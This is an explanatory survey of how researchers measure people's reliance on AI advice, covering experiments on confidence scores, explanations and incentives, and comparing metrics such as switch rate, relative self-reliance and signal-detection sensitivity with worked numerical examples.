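Zhang and colleagues wanted workers to be about as accurate as the model. In an earlier experiment on fake reviews by Lai and Tan, the model was right 87% of the time and people 51%. With a gap that large, anything that makes people follow the model more will improve their decisions, even if they follow its wrong predictions as readily as its correct ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave workers 20 practice cases and showed, beside each attribute, how many out of ten people with that attribute earned more than $50,000. On their own,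 workers were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model.

Workers earned five cents for a correct final answer and lost two cents for a wrong one, so they did best to choose whichever answer they thought was more likely. The payments gave them no reason to act against a prediction they believed, whereas the physician deciding on a biopsy can have such a reason.

Zhang and colleagues considered blind delegation the stricter test of trust. In both versions, workers who saw confidence scores relied on the model much more when its confidence was above 80%, and seemingly less when it was below 60%. Workers who didn't see the scores relied on it about equally at every confidence level. Their choices didn't show that they had learned where the model was weak, even though they had seen the correct answer after every practice case and every scored trial. The workers who saw scores could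 adjust their reliance by reading the chance of error off the screen.

Better-targeted reliance did not make the final answers more accurate. An invented example with the same overall accuracies shows why. A worker and a model each judge 200 cases.

| | Model is confident (100 cases) | Model is unsure (100 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 76 | 31 |
| Only the model right | 19 | 24 |
| Only the worker right | 3 | 20 |
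| Both wrong | 2 | 25 |

If the worker switches to the model's answer in a random half of their disagreements, she can expect to get 140 cases right. If she always switches when the model is confident and never when it is unsure, she gets 146. Her reliance then tracks the score perfectly, but her accuracy rises by only three percentage points, which could easily be too little to detect in a study of 72 people. She would do even better by following every prediction, since the model is right 150 times.

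Zhang and colleagues gave a similar explanation. When the model was confident, workers mostly agreed with it already, so they had few answers to switch. When its confidence was low, the cases were hard for workers too, and their own answers were no better than the model's. Knowing someone's marital status didn't help workers much either. Leaving it out had lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%, so it probably added little to the other seven attributes.

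A person and a model can also fail to improve on each other because the person uses the model's advice badly. To tell the two causes apart, Steyvers and Kumar suggest combining the person's and the model's independent answers statistically, then comparing the result with the person's final decisions. If the combination is more accurate, the person missed a chance to improve. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that this was common. A procedure that first collected independent answers from people and AI was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. It also did better in a comparison covering more than 50,000 choices made with advice that included explanations, except where people were no more accurate than a coin flip.

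Zhang and colleagues' second experiment replaced the confidence score with a bar chart of how each attribute had contributed to the prediction. Workers could have worked out the prediction by adding up the bars, so the experiment could not include blind delegation. Nine people took part, and the researchers compared them with two matching groups from the first experiment, one that saw confidence scores and one that saw neither aid. The workers with bar charts relied on the model about equally at every confidence level, as the group with neither aid had done, and their final answers were no more accurate.

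Groups of nine are too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two experiments. They suggested that the charts often looked sensible even when the model was unsure. For example, being married could appear as the main reason for predicting a high income whether the model was confident or almost undecided.

### Which cases to include

People have few errors to catch when a model is usually right. The AI in Kokje and colleagues' experiments was correct for 92.5% of the faces, so each block of 40 trials contained only three errors. In the condition where the 86 participants answered first, the AI was wrong on 258 trials in total. On 66 of these, participants made the same mistake as the AI, so they never saw its prediction. That left 192 chances to reject wrong advice, or about two per person, which is far too few to judge what any individual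 knew.

Researchers can include more errors by choosing cases deliberately. Zhang and colleagues used *stratified sampling*, dividing the model's confidence range, from 50% to 100%, into five equal bands and drawing eight cases at random from each. This lowered the model's accuracy on the cases shown from 84% to 75%, so a typical worker saw about ten errors in 40 trials instead of six or seven.

Choosing cases by whether the model was right causes a different problem, because it makes the model's confidence scores inaccurate for the selected cases. Suppose the model gives 100 cases a confidence of 80% and gets 80 of them right. A researcher who wants equal numbers of right and wrong predictions keeps all 20 errors and draws 20 of the correct predictions. The screen still shows 80%, but the model is right on only half of the selected cases. A participant who believes the score will appear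 to overrely because the researcher made the score inaccurate. Sampling at random within confidence bands avoids this.

Even careful stratification can change behaviour, because people notice how often a model fails. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier face-matching experiment in which people relied more on a more accurate system without being told its accuracy. Researchers can reweight the results from each confidence band to match how common such cases are in ordinary use, but reweighting doesn't show how people would have behaved if they had seen fewer errors.

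Agudo and colleagues' participants may have been unusually wary for this reason. Their AI was wrong in one case out of three, and 17% of participants went along with the error. The task was modelled on RisCanvi, a system that Catalan officials use to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. Those officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the 3.2% covers all of RisCanvi's assessments, right or wrong, and the errors in the experiment plainly contradicted the testimony.

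A study also needs both right and wrong predictions. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people financial advice that was always appropriate. When the AI advised on every decision, participants who considered themselves experts accepted its advice less as the session went on. They can't have been responding to errors, because there were none. If all the advice were wrong, someone who rejected everything out of dislike for AI would appear to detect every error.

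Seven of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used a simulated AI, which lets researchers decide when the errors occur. Steyvers and Kumar object that real models and people tend to find the same cases hard, and simulations often leave this out. If a researcher scatters errors at random, many will fall on easy cases, where people can catch them simply by knowing the answer. Random errors also have no pattern, so participants can't learn which kinds of case the model gets wrong. A simulation meant to test whether they have learned this needs a built-in weakness, such as frequent mistakes about young graduates.

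### Letting people say "I don't know"

Someone who doubts a prediction may have no better answer to offer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let people decline to answer and measured how AI advice affected this choice. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They picked details that online text rarely mentions and chose a language model that got them wrong almost every time.

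Participants typed their answers, and the researchers counted "I don't know", blanks and nonsense as declining. In the first four experiments, people with access to the AI chose whether to consult it on each question. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically. In three of the experiments, the researchers paid some participants ten cents for a right answer, deducted ten cents for a wrong one and paid nothing for declining. The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer.

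| Experiment | People | No AI | With AI | No AI, money at stake | With AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

A forced choice would have hidden much of this effect. In experiment 4, without money at stake, people without AI answered 27% of the questions correctly and 38% wrongly, and said "I don't know" to 35%. With AI, they answered 7% correctly and 92% wrongly, and said "I don't know" to 1%. Wrong answers rose by 54 percentage points, and most of that increase corresponds to the fall in "I don't know" answers. If everyone had been forced to answer, and all the people who said "I don't know" had guessed wrongly, wrong answers would have risen by only 20 points, from 73% to 93%. Researchers would have seen that people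 were less accurate with AI, but not that they had almost stopped saying "I don't know".

The AI also made people more confident. In experiment 2, with no money at stake, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 30 without the AI and 76 with it. People without the AI declined far less often in this experiment than in the others, and Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that asking for a confidence rating had encouraged them to guess. When the researchers dropped the question in experiment 3, the rate of declining rose from 17% to 32%.

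Payments made people more careful with the AI. In experiment 3, they consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their right answers rose from 11% to 16%. When the advice appeared automatically in experiment 4, right answers rose from 7% to 14%, so people must have overridden it more often. People also declined more often in both experiments, where a reminder of the payments accompanied every question. Experiment 2 mentioned the payments only at the start, and the increase in how often people declined was too small to distinguish from chance.

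With these payments, answering is worthwhile only if a person is more than 50% sure. In experiment 4, people without AI lost an average of about 0.7 cents per question, while people with AI lost about 6.5 cents. The incentives reduced people's reliance on the AI, but they still relied on it far too much.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But participants couldn't know that the researchers had chosen such an unreliable model. Stronger models often answered five of the six questions correctly, so someone used to a good chatbot had some reason to trust the advice. No one has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right.

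If participants can decline to answer, researchers also can't tell what those who decline thought of the model. Someone who read the AI's answer and then wrote "I don't know" may have judged it wrong, or may have had no idea whether it was right. A study of model errors can separate these cases by asking both whether the prediction is right and what the correct answer is, with "I don't know" available for each question.

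## Turning choices into a score

After a session, a researcher knows the model's prediction, the correct answer and what the person did on each trial. Researchers compute different scores from these data, and the scores can rank the same people differently. Suppose three people each do 100 trials of the income task, and the model is right on 80 of them. Person A follows every prediction. Person B follows 74 of the right predictions and 6 of the wrong ones, and person C follows 64 of the right predictions and 16 of the wrong ones.

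| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions followed (of 80) | 80 | 74 | 64 |
| Wrong predictions followed (of 20) | 20 | 6 | 16 |
| Agreement rate | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Correct final answers (of 100) | 80 | 88 | 68 |

The agreement rate is the same for B and C, although B gets 20 more answers right. Accuracy distinguishes B from C, but it is a poor measure of what people know about errors, because A scores higher than C without judging any predictions. Accuracy is the most common objective measure in Raees and Papangelis's review, where 16 of the 22 studies used it.

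### Switch rate and weight of advice

Some scores also need the person's first answer. Suppose B and C answered before they saw each prediction, and never changed an answer that matched the model's prediction. B's first answers were right 75 times and C's 65 times.

| Model's prediction | First answer | B: trials | B: switched | C: trials | C: switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | – | 60 | – |
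| Right | Wrong | 20 | 14 | 20 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 15 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | – | 15 | – |

The switch rate is the share of disagreements in which a person changes their first answer to the model's. B switches on 15 of 35 disagreements (43%) and C on 5 of 25 (20%). The switch rate is better evidence of the model's influence than the agreement rate, which also counts trials where the person would have given the model's answer anyway. But it doesn't depend on whether the model was right, so B could have got 43% by switching at random.

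When answers are numbers, researchers can use the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves as a share of the distance to the advice:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| ÷ |advice − first answer|

If a worker first puts the chance of a high income at 30%, the model predicts 70% and the worker revises to 40%, the weight is 10/40, or 0.25. (The fraction is upside down in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review, which would give 4.) The formula uses absolute distances, so a worker who moved away from the advice, to 20%, would also get 0.25. The weight is unstable when the first answer is close to the advice. A worker who started at 69% and ended at 72% would have a weight of 3. In a yes-or-no task, each disagreement has a weight of 0 or 1, and the average weight is the switch rate.

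The weight of advice doesn't depend on the correct answer either. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* had an average weight of about 0.5, but this alone doesn't show whether they recognised bad advice. To find out, a researcher has to average the weights separately for good and bad advice.

### Overreliance and underreliance rates

The simplest overreliance rate is the share of wrong predictions that a person follows, and the simplest underreliance rate is the share of right predictions that a person rejects. A's overreliance and underreliance rates are 100% and 0%, B's are 30% and 7.5%, and C's are 80% and 20%.

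Neither rate means much without the other. C follows 80% of the wrong predictions and 80% of the right ones, as would someone who rejected one prediction in five at random. Someone who rejected every prediction would have no overreliance. Of the 13 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review that reported overreliance, five did not report underreliance. In those five, a fall in overreliance might mean only that people had become more suspicious of every prediction.

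Researchers also divide by different numbers. For C, three definitions of overreliance give 80%, 20% and 4%.

| Definition of the overreliance rate | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions followed ÷ all wrong predictions | 6/20 = 30% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Switches from right to wrong ÷ trials where the person was right and the model wrong | 1/15 = 7% | 1/5 = 20% |
| Switches from right to wrong ÷ all disagreements | 1/35 = 3% | 1/25 = 4% |

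The first definition includes the 15 trials on which C had already made the same mistake as the model. The third definition is the formula in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review. It depends partly on how often the person and the model disagree when the model is right, which has nothing to do with following wrong advice. Under any of these definitions, following a wrong prediction may have been the sensible choice at the time, which is why *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* separates how often people follow advice from how well they tell situations apart.

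Raees and Papangelis found little consensus on which measures to use. They sorted the 22 studies into three views of appropriate reliance. Ten studies took the *traditional* view, which compares the person's final answer with the model's prediction and the truth. Another ten took the *appropriateness* view, which also uses the person's first answer and leaves out trials where that answer matched the prediction. Two took the *dominance* view, which is based on whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the person.

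The same trial can have a different name under each view. When a person starts out wrong, receives correct advice and adopts it, this is called appropriate reliance in the traditional view, correct AI reliance in the appropriateness view, and "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

The two ratios of the appropriateness view come from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023). The paper excludes trials where a person's first answer matched the advice because, if the person keeps that answer, it is unclear whether they relied on the AI or on their own judgement.

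- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) = switches to correct advice ÷ trials where the first answer was wrong and the advice right
- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) = right first answers kept ÷ trials where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

B's RAIR is 14/20 (70%) and RSR is 14/15 (93%). C's RAIR is 4/20 (20%) and RSR is 4/5 (80%). A, who always follows the AI, has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%.

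C keeps the first answer in 80% of disagreements whether the model is right or wrong, so C's RSR of 80% does not show that C recognises wrong advice. Anyone who switches at the same rate *s* in both situations has a RAIR of *s* and an RSR of 1 − *s*, which add up to 100%. The amount by which the sum exceeds 100% therefore measures how well a person tells right advice from wrong when they disagree with the model. The excess is 63 percentage points for B and zero for A and C.

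Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were real or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Half of them also saw which words had influenced the AI. Without these explanations, the average RAIR was 29.6% and the average RSR 71.9%. So when the advice contradicted their first answer, people switched to it on average 29.6% of the time if it was correct and 28.1% of the time if it was wrong. They barely distinguished correct advice from wrong advice, although the researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could largely recognise wrong advice.

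With explanations, RAIR rose to 38.9% and RSR fell slightly, to 69.5%. Schemmer and colleagues argued that people had not simply become more willing to follow the AI, because RSR would then have fallen significantly. This is weak evidence, since a real fall could easily fail to reach significance in a study of this size. Judging by their test statistics, the true drop in RSR could be as large as 10 points, which would cancel the rise in RAIR. The sum of the two ratios rose by about 7 points, with a standard error of roughly 6 if they varied independently, so it is unclear whether the explanations improved discrimination.

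*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples raised RAIR and lowered RSR. If only one ratio had been reported, the choice of ratio would have determined whether the examples looked like a success or a failure. The same pattern would appear if people had merely become more willing to switch to the AI's answer.

The ratios can also show whether a person improves on the model. Each wrong prediction that a person rejects adds one correct answer to the model's total, and each right prediction they reject removes one. B rejects 14 wrong predictions and 6 right ones, finishing 8 ahead of the model. C rejects 4 wrong predictions and 16 right ones, finishing 12 behind. Schemmer and colleagues go further and reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for complementary performance, which none of their groups achieved.

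Leaving out the trials where the person and the model agree is a problem for studying model errors, because it excludes the errors the person missed. C's RSR is based on only five of the model's 20 errors, since C missed the other 15. Those 15 trials give little evidence that C knows where the model goes wrong, though they don't show that the model misled C.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates discrimination from the general readiness to reject. In its basic model, each prediction produces some doubt in the person, and wrong predictions produce more doubt on average. The person rejects a prediction when the doubt passes a threshold. *Sensitivity*, *d*′, is the distance between the average doubt for wrong predictions and for right ones, in standard deviations. The *criterion*, *c*, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint of the two averages. *Theoretical,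 Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the same basic model, in which both kinds of case follow bell curves of equal width.

Count the rejection of a wrong prediction as a *hit* and the rejection of a right one as a *false alarm*. Then:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. B's hit rate is 14/20, or 70%, and the false-alarm rate is 6/80, or 7.5%. These convert to 0.52 and −1.44, so *d*′ is 1.96 and *c* is 0.46. C's hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 20%, so *d*′ is 0 and *c* is 0.84. A positive *c* means the person is reluctant to reject.

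Two people can have similar sensitivity and still score differently. Someone who rejects 17 of the 20 wrong predictions and 13 of the 80 right ones has a *d*′ of 2.02, about the same as B's, but a *c* close to zero. This person catches three more errors than B but rejects seven more correct predictions, and so gets 84 answers right, compared with B's 88.

A's *d*′ is undefined, because both of A's rates are zero and *z*(0) is minus infinity. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of trials. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used this correction to measure how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones. The correction gives A a hit rate of 0.5/21 and a false-alarm rate of 0.5/81, which makes *d*′ 0.52. A never rejected a prediction, so this *d*′ is above zero only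 because there were fewer wrong predictions than right ones.

Adding amounts in proportion to the number of trials of each type avoids this. A's hit rate becomes 0.2/20.4 and the false-alarm rate 0.8/81.6. Both equal 0.98%, so *d*′ is zero. A study in which many people always follow the model should use the proportional version, or the average *d*′ will rise with the number of people who never reject anything.

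*Beyond AI advice* applied signal detection to ten datasets, using only trials where the person and the AI disagreed. It counted accepting correct advice as a hit, which leaves *d*′ unchanged but reverses the sign of *c*. On average, people adopted 34% of the correct advice and 20% of the wrong advice. These averages correspond to a *d*′ of about 0.43. The study concluded that people couldn't tell good advice from bad well enough and also took too little advice.

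The choice of trials can change what the criterion seems to mean. Over all 100 trials, C's *c* is 0.84, which suggests reluctance to reject the model's advice. On only the 25 trials where C and the model disagree, C rejects 80% of the advice and *c* is −0.84, which suggests eagerness to reject it. Both values are correct, because C usually gives the same answer as the model but rarely switches to the model's answer when they differ.

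*d*′ comes closest to the definition of discrimination, but none of the objective measures that Raees and Papangelis list is a signal-detection measure. With only one hit rate and one false-alarm rate per person, researchers can't check whether the bell curves have equal widths. A person can also get a high *d*′ without knowing the model. B's first answers, given before B saw any predictions, contradicted 75% of the wrong predictions and 25% of the right ones, which gives a *d*′ of 1.35.

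### When few trials qualify

RSR is calculated only from trials where the person is right and the model is wrong, and there may be few of these. Schemmer and colleagues gave each participant 16 reviews, eight of them with wrong advice. People were right about 55% of the time on their own, so a typical participant had four or five chances to keep a right answer against wrong advice. With four chances, RSR can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and if someone's true rate is 70%, their measured rate will have a standard error of 23 percentage points.

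Even 100 trials may not be enough to tell B and C apart by the share of right answers they kept. C kept four out of five, so the 95% confidence interval for C's true rate runs from about 38% to 96%. B kept 14 out of 15, and B's interval, about 70% to 99%, overlaps with C's. The interval for *d*′ is roughly 1.3 to 2.7 for B and −0.7 to 0.7 for C. These do not overlap, because *d*′ uses all 20 wrong predictions and all 80 right ones.

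If a person's true RSR is 70%, a researcher needs about 21 qualifying trials to measure it with a standard error of 10 percentage points. If the model is wrong on a fifth of all trials and the person is right on half of those, getting 21 qualifying trials takes about 210 trials in total. For someone like C, who is right on only a quarter of the model's errors, it takes about 420. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* used 60 trials, and most studies can't use many more, so RSR is usually better for comparing groups than for describing individuals.

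Groups also have to be large. Schemmer and colleagues had about 100 people in each group, and their test statistics imply standard errors of about 4 points for the difference in RSR and 5 for the difference in RAIR. A study of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 11 points in RSR or 13 in RAIR.

Some participants have no qualifying trials. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reports a person's ratios only when at least one trial qualifies. This rule avoids dividing by zero, but a person with a single qualifying trial still scores either 0% or 100%. It also excludes people selectively, since those who were never right when the model was wrong have no RSR.

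Liu also uses a measure that avoids small denominators. It compares a person's accuracy before and after the advice on all trials where the model was wrong. B goes from 15 correct answers out of 20 to 14, and C goes from 5 to 4. Both lose 5 percentage points, although their overreliance rates under the simplest definition are 30% and 80%. This measure has to be paired with the same comparison for correct advice, where B gains 14 correct answers and C gains 4, because otherwise someone who ignores all advice looks ideal. In data from an art task, Liu found that people who resisted misleading advice better tended to do worse when the AI was right.

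### Analysis by person and by case

A researcher can calculate a group's RSR by averaging people's individual ratios or by pooling all the qualifying trials. For B and C, the average of 93% and 80% is 87%, while pooling gives 18 out of 20, or 90%. Pooling gives more weight to people with more qualifying trials. For RSR these are people who know more of the answers, and for RAIR they are people who make more mistakes. Averaging gives everyone equal weight, even if one person has a single qualifying trial and another has fifteen.

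A study needs enough cases as well as enough participants. If 100 participants judge the same eight wrong predictions, the study has 800 judgements but only eight model errors. One absurd prediction that everybody rejects can raise the group's score. Recruiting another 100 participants would measure the response to those eight errors more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether people notice other errors.

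Researchers can deal with both problems by analysing individual trials. A logistic regression can estimate the odds that a person follows a prediction, with separate terms for each person and each case. The change in those odds when the prediction is right then measures discrimination. If the study compares two displays, the interaction between display and correctness shows whether one of them improved discrimination or only made people follow more predictions.

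This distinction changed the conclusion of *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it broke its advice down. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the interaction was not distinguishable from zero. The paper therefore warned against concluding that explanations had helped people tell correct advice from incorrect. The estimate was imprecise, so a moderate improvement is still possible.

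Appropriate reliance can rise simply because people follow a mostly accurate model more often. Suppose C follows a random 90% of predictions instead of a random 80%. C now follows 72 right predictions and 18 wrong ones, and gets 74 answers correct instead of 68, but C's *d*′ is still zero.

### Splitting real results by model correctness

A small change in overall accuracy can hide large changes in opposite directions. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The tasks resembled overseeing AI, such as deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. Some people worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from the language model Sonnet, in random order, each with a short rationale. In a third condition, Gemini divided the question into subtasks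 and filled in the answers it was confident about.

For each question, Shi and colleagues took the most common answer among three raters. They then split the results by whether the model had been right when answering alone.

| Condition | Model right | Model wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, split by Sonnet's answers | 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
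| No help, split by Gemini's answers | 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| Subtasks with Gemini | 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

With Sonnet's candidates, overall accuracy hardly changed, because the gain on questions Sonnet got right added 4.8 points and the loss on those it got wrong subtracted 5.6. With Gemini's subtasks, overall accuracy rose, although raters corrected far fewer of the model's errors. When human reviewers are meant to catch the AI's mistakes, their accuracy on questions the AI got wrong matters most, and overall accuracy alone would not have shown that it fell.

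These figures don't prove that the assistance caused the change, because the raters in different conditions may have differed in ability or effort. Shi and colleagues collected each condition in a separate study and could not establish that they had assigned people at random, so they describe the comparison as observational.

"Model wrong" also refers to the answer that Sonnet or Gemini gave alone, not necessarily the advice raters saw. On two of the eight datasets, the standalone models could search the web and the assistants could not. A rater might therefore have seen a correct suggestion on a question counted as "model wrong", or a wrong one on a question counted as "model right". The fall from 36.7% to 20.6% shows that raters' mistakes overlapped more with the model's, but it does not measure overreliance.

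They also looked at trials where the advice on the screen included the right candidate but Sonnet had ranked a wrong one first. Raters didn't know the ranking. Among those who chose one of the candidates, only 11% picked the right one on a dataset about detecting lies, and 16% on a dataset about people's preferences between responses.

Taking the most common of three answers also exaggerates the difference between questions that people find easy and those they find hard. Suppose each rater has a 70% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, independently of the others. A majority of three will be right 78% of the time, and a majority of seven 87%. If each rater has only a 30% chance, the figures fall to 22% and 13%. The percentages in the table therefore don't describe a typical individual.

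Conditions with different numbers of raters aren't comparable either. Shi and colleagues discovered this on one dataset, where older data gave the unassisted condition about seven answers per question, while the assisted conditions had about three. The extra votes made unassisted people look better and reversed the apparent effect of assistance until the researchers removed the older data.

The researchers found a second artefact in a dataset of true-or-false judgements. Their software rejected answers in an unexpected format, such as "1. TRUE" instead of "1: TRUE". It discarded 25.8% of the answers from people working alone but only 0.08% from those using Gemini's subtasks, where the interface controlled the format. This difference accounted for most of the subtasks' apparent advantage on that dataset.

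## Deciding what a well-informed person would do

A person can know exactly where a model is weak and still be better off following it there, because she might do even worse on her own. Suppose that in the income task the model is correct for 70% of young graduates and 90% of everyone else. Two workers, Ana and Ruth, have learned this. The table also shows how often each of them is correct without the model.

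| | Young graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 70% | 90% |
| Ana | 55% | 75% |
| Ruth | 80% | 75% |

A rational person compares the chance that the model is right with the chance that she is right, using whatever she can see before she chooses. If all errors are equally bad, Ana should follow the model every time. Ruth should use her own answers for young graduates and follow the model for everyone else.

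Now suppose they each judge 100 young graduates and 100 other people. Ruth's unaided answers compare with the model's like this:

| | Young graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | 70 |
| Only the model right | 15 | 20 |
| Only Ruth right | 25 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 5 |

Ruth uses her own answers for the graduates, so she rejects 25 of the model's 40 errors and only 15 of its 160 correct predictions. Her *d*′ is about 1.6. Ana knows just as much about the model, but she follows all 40 errors and her *d*′ is zero. She would make the same choices if she knew only that the model is right 80% of the time overall, so we can't tell from her choices whether she has noticed the problem with graduates.

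The example assumes that neither worker can tell cases apart within a group. Suppose instead that Ana is certain, and right, about ten of the 100 graduates and guesses on the other 90. Her accuracy is still 55%, but she should overrule the model whenever it contradicts her on those ten. Those rejections would reflect her knowledge of incomes rather than of the model.

### Payoffs and effort

The best choice also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a worker knows the model's record but has no useful opinion of her own about incomes. If all errors are equally bad, she should follow every prediction. Now suppose she is deciding on loans. Lending to someone who earns above $50,000 makes $1, lending to someone who earns less loses $3, and refusing makes nothing. She should lend only if the chance of "above" is more than 75%. When the model predicts "above" for a young graduate, the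 chance is 70% (assuming its "above" and "below" predictions are equally reliable), so she should refuse the loan even though the prediction is probably right. When it predicts "above" for anyone else, the chance is 90%, so she should lend.

Her choices now show that she knows about the weakness, which they didn't when the payoffs were equal. Researchers can test whether people have learned about a weakness by setting the break-even point between the model's accuracy in the weak group and its accuracy elsewhere. A worker might also refuse loans to young graduates because she thinks they earn little. To rule this out, researchers could reverse the payoffs on half the trials, so that refusing someone who earns above $50,000 is the costly mistake. A worker who knows about the model's weakness should then lend to young graduates even when it predicts "below", while one who thinks they are badly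 paid would still refuse.

Working out a case takes effort, which is another cost. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, consider someone who can either accept the model's answer or solve the case herself. She gains *γ* for a right answer, loses *β* for a wrong one and pays *λ* in effort if she solves it. She should accept the model's answer when

P(model is right) ≥ P(she is right) − *λ*/(*γ* + *β*)

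In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, *γ* + *β* was seven cents (five plus two), so Ruth's ten-point advantage on young graduates would be worth 0.7 cents a case. If avoiding the time and trouble of solving a case is worth more than that to her, she should accept the prediction. At the workers' average rate of pay, 0.7 cents is about three seconds' work. Those workers had to answer before they chose, so they had already made the effort. Designs that show the prediction from the start let people avoid that effort.

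Holstein and colleagues call it overreliance when someone accepts the answer of a less accurate model to save effort, even though this is her best choice under their own formula. Her choice is a problem for an employer who wants accurate answers, but it doesn't show that she misunderstands the model. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) similarly argues that when a task has around a thousand possible answers, finding the right one may take more effort than it is worth, so a rational person may settle for less informative evidence that is easier to get.

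In an experiment with 180 people, Holstein and colleagues varied only the payments. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or chose to classify the photograph themselves.

| Payment for a right answer | Share of AI answers accepted |
|---|---|
| 6p | 51% |
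| 3p, plus 3p for solving it oneself | 13% |
| 3p, plus 6p for solving it oneself when the AI's confidence was low | 20% |

The AI and the information about it were the same in all three groups, so the large differences in reliance came from the payments. Both bonuses made people accept fewer of the AI's answers, even on photographs where the AI usually did better than people. Some participants chose to solve a case and then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus. Accuracy hardly changed (64%, 63% and 65%). The paper reports the differences in accuracy as statistically significant, but they are about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is normally far too small to distinguish from chance with 60 people per group.

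Payoffs can include a person's image as well as money. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) studied how concern for one's image affects reliance on an AI that participants knew was 85% accurate. This concern made participants follow the AI 4.5 percentage points less often, and the answers they gave instead were right only about 25% of the time.

### Judging the outcome or the strategy

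*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes two ways of judging reliance. *Outcome-graded* reliance follows the usual definition, in which appropriateness depends on whether the AI's recommendation turns out to be right. *Strategy-graded* reliance is appropriate if a person accepts the recommendation when she should expect the AI to do better than she would, and rejects it otherwise.

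They object to grading by outcome for two reasons. First, it makes the quality of a choice depend on luck. A patient who saw the best doctor in the world would count as having chosen badly if the treatment failed. Second, identical choices can get opposite grades. Suppose two loan applicants have the same details and the AI predicts that both will repay, but only one does. A loan officer who follows both predictions would count as having relied appropriately once and overrelied once, although she could see no difference between the applicants.

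Strategy grading requires the researcher to decide what information the person should have used. Ruth is right 77.5% of the time overall and the model 80%, so if she knows only these averages, she should follow every prediction. If she knows the figures for each group, she should reject the model's answers about young graduates whenever she disagrees. Rejecting those answers is therefore underreliance if she is judged on the averages, but appropriate if she is judged on the group figures. Fok and Weld describe other kinds of knowledge a person might use. Experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they recognise the kind of scene it gets wrong. Someone who knows that an AI rarely gives false positives can accept its positive answers and check only the negative ones.

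In another of Fok and Weld's examples, Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 classes with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations let both of them tell exactly when it is right. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. With the AI, they reach 82% and 55%. Outcome grading gives both a nearly perfect score, which Fok and Weld consider a flaw because the two people's accuracy is so different. But if the aim is to measure understanding of model errors, the score is right, since both can tell exactly which of the AI's answers are wrong.

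In the blog post *Explainable AI works, but only when we don't need it*, the researcher Jessica Hullman (2023) wrote that the usual definition of appropriate reliance "can be shown to be incoherent in various ways". She gave the example of a person who follows an AI because they correctly judge that it is more likely to be right than they are. If the AI turns out to be wrong, most researchers would call this overreliance. The statistician Andrew Gelman compared following the AI to taking an even-money bet that a die will land on 1, 2, 3 or 4, which is a good bet even if the die lands on 5. A reader pointed out that failing to see a cat in a photograph is a mistake in a way that failing to foresee an unlikely event isn't. Judging reliance by its outcome is therefore fairer in emulation tasks, where a careful person could have seen the answer, than in discovery tasks.

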